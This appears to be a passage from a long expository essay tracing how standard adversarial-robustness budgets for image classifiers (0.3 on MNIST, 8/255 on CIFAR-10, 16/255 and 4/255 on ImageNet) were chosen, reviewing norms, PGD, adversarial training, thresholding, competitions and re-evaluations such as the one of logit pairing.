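# How perturbation budgets such as 8/255 were chosen and what they commit to

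## What a perturbation budget is and what it assumes

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, programs that name the thing in a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly, searched for a very small change that would alter the answer, and found one for every image they tried. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, but in one set a network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

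A perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attacker may make to an input. A few values recur in the literature: 0.3 for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 4/255 or 16/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Each value caps the change to any single pixel value. The budget is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. Researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, so the budget is the main limit on the attacker.

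### Pixel values and norms

Digital images commonly store each pixel value as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255. A greyscale pixel has one value and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. One step on this scale is called a pixel level. Researchers often divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes one level equal to 1/255, or about 0.0039.

Both scales appear in print, sometimes in the same paper, so an ε is hard to interpret without knowing its scale. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues give their budget as 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. The 0.3 is on the 0-to-1 scale and the 8 counts pixel levels, so the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large. Other scales are also used. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy write 0.007 for a single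 pixel level on ImageNet, because their network converts its inputs to a wider range than 0 to 1.

One also has to know the norm, the rule that turns thousands of separate changes into one number. Write δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ for the changes to the n values of an image. The two norms in common use are:

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

A budget of ε allows any change whose norm is at most ε, provided the result is still a valid image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that under L∞, any number of pixels may each change by up to ε. L2 instead limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker may spread across many values or concentrate in a few. Szegedy and colleagues used a third measure, the L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the image. This gives a typical change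 per value, and their ImageNet examples averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 pixel levels.

The L2 norm of a uniform change grows with the size of the image, so an L2 budget does not carry over from one dataset to another. The last column below shows the L2 norm when every value moves by the full L∞ budget.

| L∞ budget | Image size | Pixel levels | Share of range | L2 norm if every value moves fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
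| 0.3 (MNIST) | 28 × 28, grey | 76.5 | 30% | 8.4 |
| 8/255 (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32, colour | 8 | 3.1% | 1.74 |
| 4/255 (ImageNet) | 299 × 299, colour | 4 | 1.6% | 8.1 |
| 16/255 (ImageNet) | 299 × 299, colour | 16 | 6.3% | 32.5 |

### One small image at 8/255

For example, a CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue values (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). At 8/255, each value may rise or fall by up to eight levels, which is 3.1% of the range. A red value of 100 can become any of the 17 values from 92 to 108. If no value in the image is within eight levels of 0 or 255, the budget allows 17^3072 different 8-bit images, or about 10^3780. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^7398 images possible in this format, but still far too many to check one by one.

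Researchers commonly use an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which allows a different set of images than a limit of 8/255 on each value. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by only 2.3 levels, but an attacker can concentrate it to move 254 of the 3,072 values by eight levels each, or a single value by 127. Each budget therefore allows some images that the other excludes, and a model that withstands attacks under one may fail under the other.

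Goodfellow and colleagues used a calculation about linear functions to explain why a 3% change can matter to a classifier. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε × m × n. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, this is about 96m. Changing a single value of average weight from 0 to 1, its entire range, would change the sum by only m. The small changes add up, but the L∞ norm measures only the largest one.

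Attack software usually works with real numbers, while image files store integers. Carlini and Wagner round their results to the nearest integer pixel value and count only attacks that still work afterwards. They needed to check this because some of their attacks made only tiny changes. On ImageNet, they could fool one network by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### Why the attacker needs a limit

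Without a limit on how much an image can change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A classifier that then output "dog" would be right, so counting that output as an error would be meaningless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to check attack software. An attack with no limit should succeed every time, because it can swap in an image from another class. If it fails, the researcher has applied it incorrectly.

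The same problem arises at large budgets below the full range. Suppose two images of different classes differ by no more than 2ε in any value. The image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that halfway image only one label, so an attacker can make it misclassify at least one of the two originals. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a figure that reflects a weak attack and is little evidence of the model's robustness.

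Below 0.5, the sensible limit depends on the images. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

The limit does not have to be a norm. Carlini and colleagues point out that for malware, the natural condition is that the altered program still does its damage, however much of the code has changed. Norms are practical because a computer can calculate them instantly, without a person having to look at the input.

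### How researchers measure and train against a budget

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. An image counts as a failure if even one of the 10^3780 allowed changes makes the model misclassify it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

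The usual starting point is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack begins at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the model's loss, which indicates for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the model's error worse. It then moves every value a small step α in the harmful direction, and pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to the edge:

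x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label, and Π the step that returns the image to the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each. Together these steps could move a value 14 levels, so Π is needed to keep the change within eight.

Their results also show how much a robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it. One CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of eight levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty.

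Adversarial training uses the same attack to build a model. For each batch of training images, the researcher runs PGD against the current model and trains on the altered images in place of the originals. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The label y stays fixed inside the brackets however the image changes. If an allowed change would lead people to label the image differently, the procedure still trains the model to predict y. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) warn of this in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*.

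A certified model comes with a mathematical proof that, for given images, no perturbation within a stated budget can change its prediction. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, though Croce and colleagues say this bound is often very loose. Carlini and colleagues note that the proofs apply only to the images examined, not to new ones.

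Researchers can measure robustness without choosing a budget in advance. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and reported the average size of those changes. With a fixed budget, the score depends partly on ε, so the reason for choosing that value matters.

### Four claims that people attach to a budget

When researchers write "ε = 8/255", they may have any of four claims in mind:

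- People do not notice the change.
- The true label stays the same, meaning that people would still assign the altered image to its original class.
- Real attackers face this limit.
- This is the agreed test condition.

From the start, papers have often treated the claims about visibility and labels as one. Szegedy and colleagues expected networks to withstand small changes because imperceptible ones do not normally alter what a picture shows. Mądry and colleagues say they choose the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with two images of a panda, one of them altered, that look identical to the human eye.

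It seems safe to assume that if people cannot tell two images apart, they will generally give them the same label. But people can also give the same label to images that look clearly different. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to evade automatic copyright detection. If this person crops the picture or films a television screen, viewers notice the change at once but are still watching the same match. A budget that only has to preserve labels could therefore be much larger than one that has to keep changes unnoticed. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) notes that a larger ε fools the model more often but is easier for a person to detect.

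Norms also exclude many changes that people would hardly mind. Sharif and colleagues give two examples of slightly rotated or shifted 32 by 32 images that still look much like the originals. Some pixel values had moved by at least 0.87 of the range, about 28 times the 8/255 budget, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83. Even a budget that passed every test of visibility would cover only part of what people fail to notice. (Whether viewers do fail to notice eight levels, and whether labels survive at the standard budgets, are questions for experiments.)

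The claim about real attackers has the weakest support. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they must preserve. They looked for a real product or service where the attacker had to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match needs only to preserve the content. Someone hiding a voice assistant command in an advertisement needs audio that doesn't arouse suspicion. A spammer needs only to deliver the advertisement and composes the message from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Being inconspicuous often helps, but an attacker who can't manage it can use a cruder method. For example, Gilmer and colleagues argue that knocking over a stop sign is easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, which is a popular example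 in the literature.

Later but limited evidence from security practice points the same way. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) concludes that actual attackers use simple tactics. Apruzzese (2023) reports that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, found no real incident involving adversarial examples. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful evasion might never be discovered. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders lack the access to deployed network intrusion detection models that gradient attacks require.

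Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets while accepting that they match real threats poorly. They argue that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker with more freedom, though a model that passes may fail too. They also give a reason that doesn't depend on an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. Both arguments seem to me good reasons to test at some small budget, but neither is a reason to choose eight levels over six or twelve.

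That leaves the agreed test condition, which doesn't depend on facts about eyesight or crime, only on everyone using the same number. RobustBench fixes 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under L∞ for ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues similarly require anyone who claims to have broken a defense to stay within the budget its designers stated. Such a convention can be useful even if the number is arbitrary, but Croce and colleagues do give a reason for RobustBench's thresholds. They took them from earlier literature, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same within them, so the justification has to come from the papers that first used those numbers.

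## MNIST: why pixels may move by 0.3

The first argument for an MNIST budget appeared in a footnote, where Goodfellow and colleagues note that MNIST pixels can take any value from 0 to 1 but that the images are "essentially binary", with each pixel recording roughly "ink" or "no ink". They therefore expect a classifier to handle changes within a range of width 0.5, and add that people can read the altered images without difficulty. A range of that width centred on the original value extends 0.25 in each direction, which gives ε = 0.25.

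The reason the paper's main text gives for ignoring small changes is different. It is that a classifier should not react to differences too fine for an image file to store. That would justify a budget of less than one pixel level, but 0.25 is almost 64 levels and plainly visible. The footnote's argument is about labels: if the exact shade of grey has little to do with which digit someone wrote, an attacker can change the shade a lot without changing the digit.

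However, the same reasoning could support a budget nearly twice as large as 0.25, because a pure black or pure white pixel stays on its own side of the midpoint under any change smaller than 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues do not explain why 0.5 should be the width of the whole range rather than the distance in each direction.

The one-step attack moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the model's loss. At a budget of 0.25, a softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and converts the sums to probabilities, got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adversarial training cut this kind of network's error to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same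 size still left it at 86.2%.

### From 0.25 to 0.3

A budget of 0.3 allows a range of width 0.6, which is wider than the footnote's argument supports. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) give the clearest reason for the new number in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They wanted to know how often images altered to fool one model also fool another. This required attacks that fooled the first model on almost every image, so they tried different budgets and settled on 0.3 for the one-step attack. In another experiment in the paper, they used 0.25 to keep the average size of the change similar across several kinds of attack.

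Both choices make sense for studying attacks. But an attack's success rate is a poor reason for a defender to adopt the same number, because it depends on how fragile the models of 2016 were. A defender needs to know how much a digit can change before people read it differently.

The revised text of *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which describes attacks on commercial classifiers whose inner workings the attackers could not inspect, does mention people. At 0.3, 84.24% of altered digits fooled a model hosted by the company MetaMind, and the best early attacks fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94%. The paper describes the changes in the MetaMind attack as "not affecting human recognition". It also advises against going above 0.4, because larger changes fool few additional models and people might be able to distinguish the altered images.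 A black background that has turned 40% grey is already easy to see, so the second reason is more plausible if it refers to whether people still read the same digit.

By 2017, 0.3 was a common setting. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) reports results at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues train and attack their MNIST models at 0.3. In the 2018 manual for CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, Papernot and colleagues use "fgsm with eps of 0.3" in their example of how to report results. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a one-step attack.

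Mądry and colleagues made 0.3 the standard limit for MNIST, but they say only that they train and evaluate against perturbations of that size, not why they chose it. The same team then set up a public contest, *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), in which attackers may change each pixel by at most 0.3. They don't explain the limit there either.

### The robust accuracy that made 0.3 a benchmark

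An ordinary network trained by Mądry and colleagues classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. They then trained a network of the same design against PGD, using 40 steps of 0.01 each. This network did far better at 0.3, even against attacks with full knowledge of its parameters:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One step | 95.6% |
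| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

Attacks with more steps and more starting points lowered the model's accuracy by several points, but no attack in the table broke it. The team's CIFAR-10 model had only 45.8% accuracy at a budget about a tenth as large.

The contest tested whether outsiders could find stronger attacks. Madry and colleagues at first kept the network's parameters secret, then released them in October 2017 and ranked attacks that used them. Their own best entry lowered the network's accuracy to 89.62%. The most successful attack, submitted in August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%, a difference of 1.6 points after almost four years of work by specialists. The contest closed to new entries in May 2022. The model withstands most changes that attackers can find within 0.3, although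 its accuracy drops sharply soon beyond that limit. Its apparent strength does not seem to be the result of weak early attacks, as it was for many other defenses of the period.

### Why the budget must stay below 0.5

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every digit uniformly grey, so any useful budget has to be smaller. Mądry and colleagues criticised *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) for reporting 70% accuracy at 0.7. Shaham and colleagues had trained networks against worst-case changes and plotted their accuracy under the one-step attack at a range of budgets.

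The one-step attack misses the grey image because it always moves a pixel by the full budget. With a budget of 0.7, a black pixel either becomes 0.7 or stays black, because pixel values can't go below 0. A white pixel becomes 0.3 or stays white. The attack never sets pixels to 0.5, which would have erased every digit.

This ceiling doesn't determine how far below 0.5 the budget should be. At 0.3, people might already misread some altered digits, and a classifier could still score well by giving those digits their original labels.

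### Thresholding removes most of the attack

MNIST has a property that makes a budget of 0.3 much less demanding than it sounds. Take an image whose background pixels are all exactly 0 and whose ink pixels are all exactly 1. After any attack within 0.3, the background values lie between 0 and 0.3 and the ink values between 0.7 and 1. Now set every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1. This recovers the original image exactly, whatever the attacker did:

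| | Background | Ink |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 1 |
| Possible values after the attack | 0 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Value after a cut at 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Rounding each pixel to black or white works on such an image at any budget below 0.5, and the classifier applied afterward needs no special training. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that text recognition systems commonly convert scans to black and white before reading them. It suggests that skipping this step may account for almost all the success of adversarial examples on MNIST.

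MNIST images are almost binary. Tramèr and colleagues calculate that in an average image, over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If each pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only the pixels in that middle range, at most about 47 of the 784. When Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding step before an ordinary network, a multi-step attack caused at most 11.4% error, very close to the 10.7% error of the adversarially trained network in Mądry and colleagues' hardest test.

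Those 47 pixels matter more than this comparison suggests, though. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues attacked several models with a much wider range of methods. A cut hinders gradient attacks because a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. Schott and colleagues therefore included attacks that need no gradients, and for the others they estimated gradients as if the cut were not there. They counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. At 0.3, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network, 64% for a network with a cut, and 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

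These were different networks, so the gaps are only a rough guide, but thresholding alone appears to provide most of the robustness in the famous result, with adversarial training adding a substantial amount. Schott and colleagues put more weight on the median size of the smallest change that fools a model. Because the two defended networks tie at 0.34 on that measure, Schott and colleagues describe adversarial training as not much better than simple thresholding.

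### The trained network found the threshold by itself

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their network to see how it resisted attack. The first layer has 32 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. After adversarial training, only three were in use, and each had a single nonzero weight. A filter with one weight can't detect an edge or a curve. It only multiplies each pixel value x by a constant α. The network then subtracts another constant β and replaces any negative result with zero:

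output = max(0, αx − β)

Any pixel value below β/α gives an output of zero. If that cutoff is 0.5, for instance, an attack limited to 0.3 cannot raise a background pixel of 0.2 or lower past it, so the output stays at zero. The first layer thus passes on three copies of the image, each with a different threshold. The network learned to do this through training against PGD.

The researchers then tried to build this and other features of the trained network into models by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled these models on every test image. Tramèr and colleagues' successful cut was a different kind of threshold. A cut at 0.5 turns every value above it into 1, which removes changes to the ink as well as to the background. The hand-built filters only set values below their cutoff to zero, so if an attacker lowers an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7, the change still reaches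 the later layers.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) gives further evidence that much of the robustness on MNIST comes from thresholding. Its theoretical part compares two artificial kinds of data, one with nearly binary values and one with values spread along a bell curve. Without attacks, a classifier needs a similar number of examples to learn either kind. Under L∞ attacks, it needs about √d times fewer examples for the nearly binary data, where d is the number of input values, provided it can apply a threshold. In the experiments, adding an explicit thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed to train a robust network.

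### Whether MNIST is a poor test

Tramèr and colleagues warn that results on MNIST do not always carry over to harder tasks, and suggest that MNIST's near-binary pixels are the reason. They know of no similarly simple way to clean up ImageNet photographs. A new defense that scores well on MNIST at 0.3 may only have found another way to threshold the pixels.

Schott and colleagues use some of the same evidence to argue that MNIST is still an unsolved problem. They would call it solved if a model reached 99% accuracy on unaltered digits and could be fooled only by images that also look ambiguous to people. Mądry and colleagues' network falls well short of this once the attacker has a different kind of budget:

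- Under L2, the median change needed to fool it was 1.4, not much more than the 1.1 for an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even at 4.5.
- If the attacker could change any pixels by any amount, the median number needed was four. An ordinary network took nine.
- Starting from random noise, Schott and colleagues could produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as a digit with over 90% confidence.

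The threshold helps explain the second result. It removes many small changes, but a pixel that goes from black to white crosses any cutoff. The threshold may also explain why the L2 figures differ so much. Mądry and colleagues measured L2 robustness with PGD, which gets no gradient from pixels that the filters have zeroed out, but the attack that brought the median down to 1.4 doesn't use gradients.

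Other small departures from the L∞ budget have similar effects. Tramèr and colleagues rotated digits by 20 degrees before attacking them at 0.3. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error, but adding the attack cut accuracy to 65% for both the thresholded network and Mądry and colleagues' network. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both below 50%. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) tests attacks that shift brightness between neighbouring pixels and finds thresholding only slightly better than no defense.

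I think both conclusions are right. MNIST is a hard test of whether a model reads digits as people do, but a single score at 0.3 under L∞ is a poor guide to whether a method will work on photographs.

### Certified models at 0.1 to 0.4

Certified training on MNIST uses budgets from 0.1 to 0.4. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples*, for example, includes a model certified for changes of up to 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues describe the first certified results on the dataset as covering "small perturbations".

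One reason to start with a small budget is that it is easier to certify. A common method calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take under any allowed change to the image. The proof succeeds if the correct class has the highest score in every case. For a unit that takes all 784 pixels as input with weights of average size m, the range extends 784 × ε × m in each direction, which is about 78m at ε = 0.1 and 314m at 0.4. Later layers usually widen the ranges further, because the calculation allows combinations of values that no single image could produce. At larger budgets, the ranges for different classes are more likely to overlap, which makes the proof fail even if no attack exists.

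Thresholding probably explains why certified training could reach 0.4 on MNIST. If every pixel in an image is exactly black or white, a threshold at 0.5 removes any change smaller than 0.5, so the classifier provably receives the same input. Choosing 0.3 also lets researchers compare a certified score with the results of Mądry and colleagues, while 0.4 is harder but still below 0.5, the budget at which any image can be turned entirely grey. But a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits that people read differently after a change of less than 0.5, while a thresholding model still assigns the old label with high confidence.

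## ImageNet: from one pixel level to 16/255 and down to 4/255

Photographs use the whole range between black and white, so the "ink or no ink" argument for a large MNIST budget does not apply to ImageNet. The first ImageNet budget was far smaller and was based on the argument that a classifier should ignore differences too fine for an image file to store.

### One pixel level

For problems with well-separated classes, Goodfellow and colleagues expect a classifier to give x and x + η the same label whenever ‖η‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or the file format to discard.

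This argument supports a budget of about one level and nothing larger. Suppose a camera rounds each brightness reading to the nearest level. Readings of 100.49 and 100.51 become 100 and 101, so two photographs of practically the same scene can differ by one level at any pixel. They can differ by two levels only if the readings were at least one full level apart, a gap the file format can record. The budget also depends on the format, and would be a quarter as large if the camera stored 10 bits per value instead of 8.

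The ImageNet demonstration in the same paper stays at this limit. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007, moving every pixel value by a single level, and changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

### Why 16 became the ceiling

Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, asked whether altered images would still fool a classifier after someone printed them and photographed the printout with a phone. Before printing anything, they measured how much damage different budgets did. They attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 levels, using three methods:

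- The one-step attack halved the share of correct answers even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and sank to almost zero by 128.
- The basic iterative attack, which moves each value one level at a time, did more damage than the one-step attack at budgets below 48 but stopped improving as the budget grew.
- The least-likely-class attack takes the same small steps towards whichever class the network considers least probable. It made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

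Kurakin and colleagues attribute the late drop under the one-step attack to the noise, which at high budgets makes the picture unrecognisable to people too. They then limited all further experiments to 16 levels or fewer, explaining that changes of this size are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and that attacks within this limit already cause many mistakes.

The first reason is about what people perceive, but no viewer study supported it, though later researchers did test viewers. It is also a weaker claim than invisibility, because someone who perceives a small noise has noticed the change. The second reason is about the attack's success, and it would justify a budget of 2 just as well, since the one-step attack had already halved accuracy at that budget. The measurements give some support for a ceiling near 32, where the one-step attack starts to succeed by ruining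 the picture, but they give no particular reason to choose 16.

The same three researchers then used this range for defenses. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on attacked images using 50 machines. They drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each altered training image, because a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget, and tested at 2, 4, 8 and 16. The trained network classified 77.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy under attack depended heavily on the method:

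| Attack on the trained network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely class | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

An undefended network scored 0.7% in the hardest of these tests, so at 16 levels the training had raised the score by less than one percentage point. Training on multi-step attacks did not help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suggest that resisting so many possible changes might take much larger models. The limit of 16 levels worked very well for demonstrating attacks, but defenders could not achieve robustness to changes that large in 2016.

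### A competition with four budgets

Google Brain adopted the range for a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Some teams submitted programs that altered images, and others submitted classifiers that had to withstand the alterations. The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs, kept them secret and split them into batches of 100. For each batch, they picked a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels at random and gave it to the attack programs as an input. If a program changed any pixel value by more than the budget, the organisers reduced the change to the budget.

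The attackers could not inspect or query the classifiers, so they had to use transfer attacks, building images to fool their own models and hoping the same images would also fool the classifiers.

Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, write that the size limits were meant to keep the changes imperceptible. The maximum was still 16 levels, as in 2016, but the earlier description was weaker: a small noise that people might or might not see.

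In the final round, 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses competed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer. The organisers ranked defenses by their average accuracy over all attacks, and after the contest they also computed each defense's accuracy against its single most damaging attack:

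| Defense | Rank | Average accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning team, TSAIL, trained a network to remove the noise from an image before classifying it. Its average was high partly because many of the attacks were weak. Judging by the points totals, 145 attacks counted towards the score, including targeted attacks, the best of which produced the intended label only 40.2% of the time. The budget was also drawn at random, so it averaged about 10 levels rather than 16. The entry that did best in the worst case ranked only 24th.

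The winners' high average also depended on the attackers not knowing the models. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked the same denoising method with full knowledge of the model and a budget of only 2 levels. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 0%. The accuracy of the runner-up's method, which randomly resizes and pads each image, fell from 36% to under 1%. An attacker who knows the model can thus do more with 2 levels than most contestants could with 16, so one can tell little about how hard a test is from its budget without also knowing what the attacker knows.

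A successor contest, CAAD 2018, fixed the budget at 32 levels, twice the old maximum. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, describe the rules as allowing larger perturbations but less computing time. Their untargeted attack doubled the output of an existing network trained to produce changes of up to 16 levels.

They also tried a defense that resembles thresholding on MNIST. It kept only the two highest bits of each pixel value, leaving four possible brightness levels. They expected this to remove any change of 32, but it does not do so on photographs. The lowest level covers values from 0 to 63, so an attacker who raises a value of 60 by 32 moves it into the next level. The defense misclassified 10.7% of unaltered images, and their own attack fooled it on 98.0%.

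### Adversarial logit pairing at 16/255

The most prominent claim of robustness at 16/255 came in March 2018, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) noted that nobody had yet made PGD training work on ImageNet, then did so themselves with 53 GPUs over about six days. PGD training alone gave 3.9% accuracy under attack.

They then added a second term to the training objective. A network's logits are the scores it computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training asks only that the altered image get the right label. Logit pairing also penalises the network for any difference between the logits of an image and those of its altered version:

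training loss + λ × average difference between the two sets of logits

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of attack rose to 27.9%. The attacks used budgets of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye repeated the test four months later on the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. As Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) report in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, simply raising the number of PGD steps in the released code from 20 to 100 cut accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack left 0.6% of images correctly classified:

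| Test at ε = 16/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks, as Kannan and colleagues reported | 27.9% |
| Targeted attacks, as Engstrom and colleagues measured | 0.6% |
| Untargeted attacks, as Engstrom and colleagues measured | 0.1% |

The longer attack made such a difference because logit pairing had left the loss bumpier around each image, so gradient steps took longer to find the harmful changes that still existed. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the claim for the released models, but there is no public model on which to check the original 27.9%.

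Both groups used the same budget, so the choice of 16 did not cause the collapse. But a budget alone can leave out important limits on a claim, and in this case the original claim covered only targeted attacks.

Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a classifier to confuse two similar breeds. Kurakin and colleagues had made the same point in 2016, when they introduced the least-likely-class attack to produce "more interesting mistakes", such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. A targeted attack is therefore a more impressive demonstration of what an attacker can do.

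A defense that withstands only targeted attacks has passed the easier test, because an untargeted attacker can use any of 999 wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet was meant for people evaluating attacks and does not extend to proving that a defense is secure. Accuracy at 16/255 under targeted attacks is a different quantity from accuracy under untargeted attacks, even though papers may write both with the same ε.

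Kannan and colleagues call a norm limit a simplified task that they chose because it suits benchmarks, and they expect real attackers to do something else. Two of the three authors had also co-written the 2016 paper that set the ceiling at 16.

### Down to 2/255 and 4/255

In 2019, ImageNet defenders began to report results against untargeted attacks, and the budget shrank. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain this most clearly in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, and both of their reasons concern feasibility. They say that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against than targeted ones, so researchers typically use smaller values of ε. They also found it difficult to train robust models at large budgets.

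They wanted to train models with less computation. "Free" training uses a single gradient calculation both to alter the images and to update the model, and repeats each batch several times so that the changes can build up. With this method, they trained an ImageNet model on one workstation with four graphics processors in about two days. An earlier team had needed 128 processors to reach 35.8% accuracy under targeted attacks.

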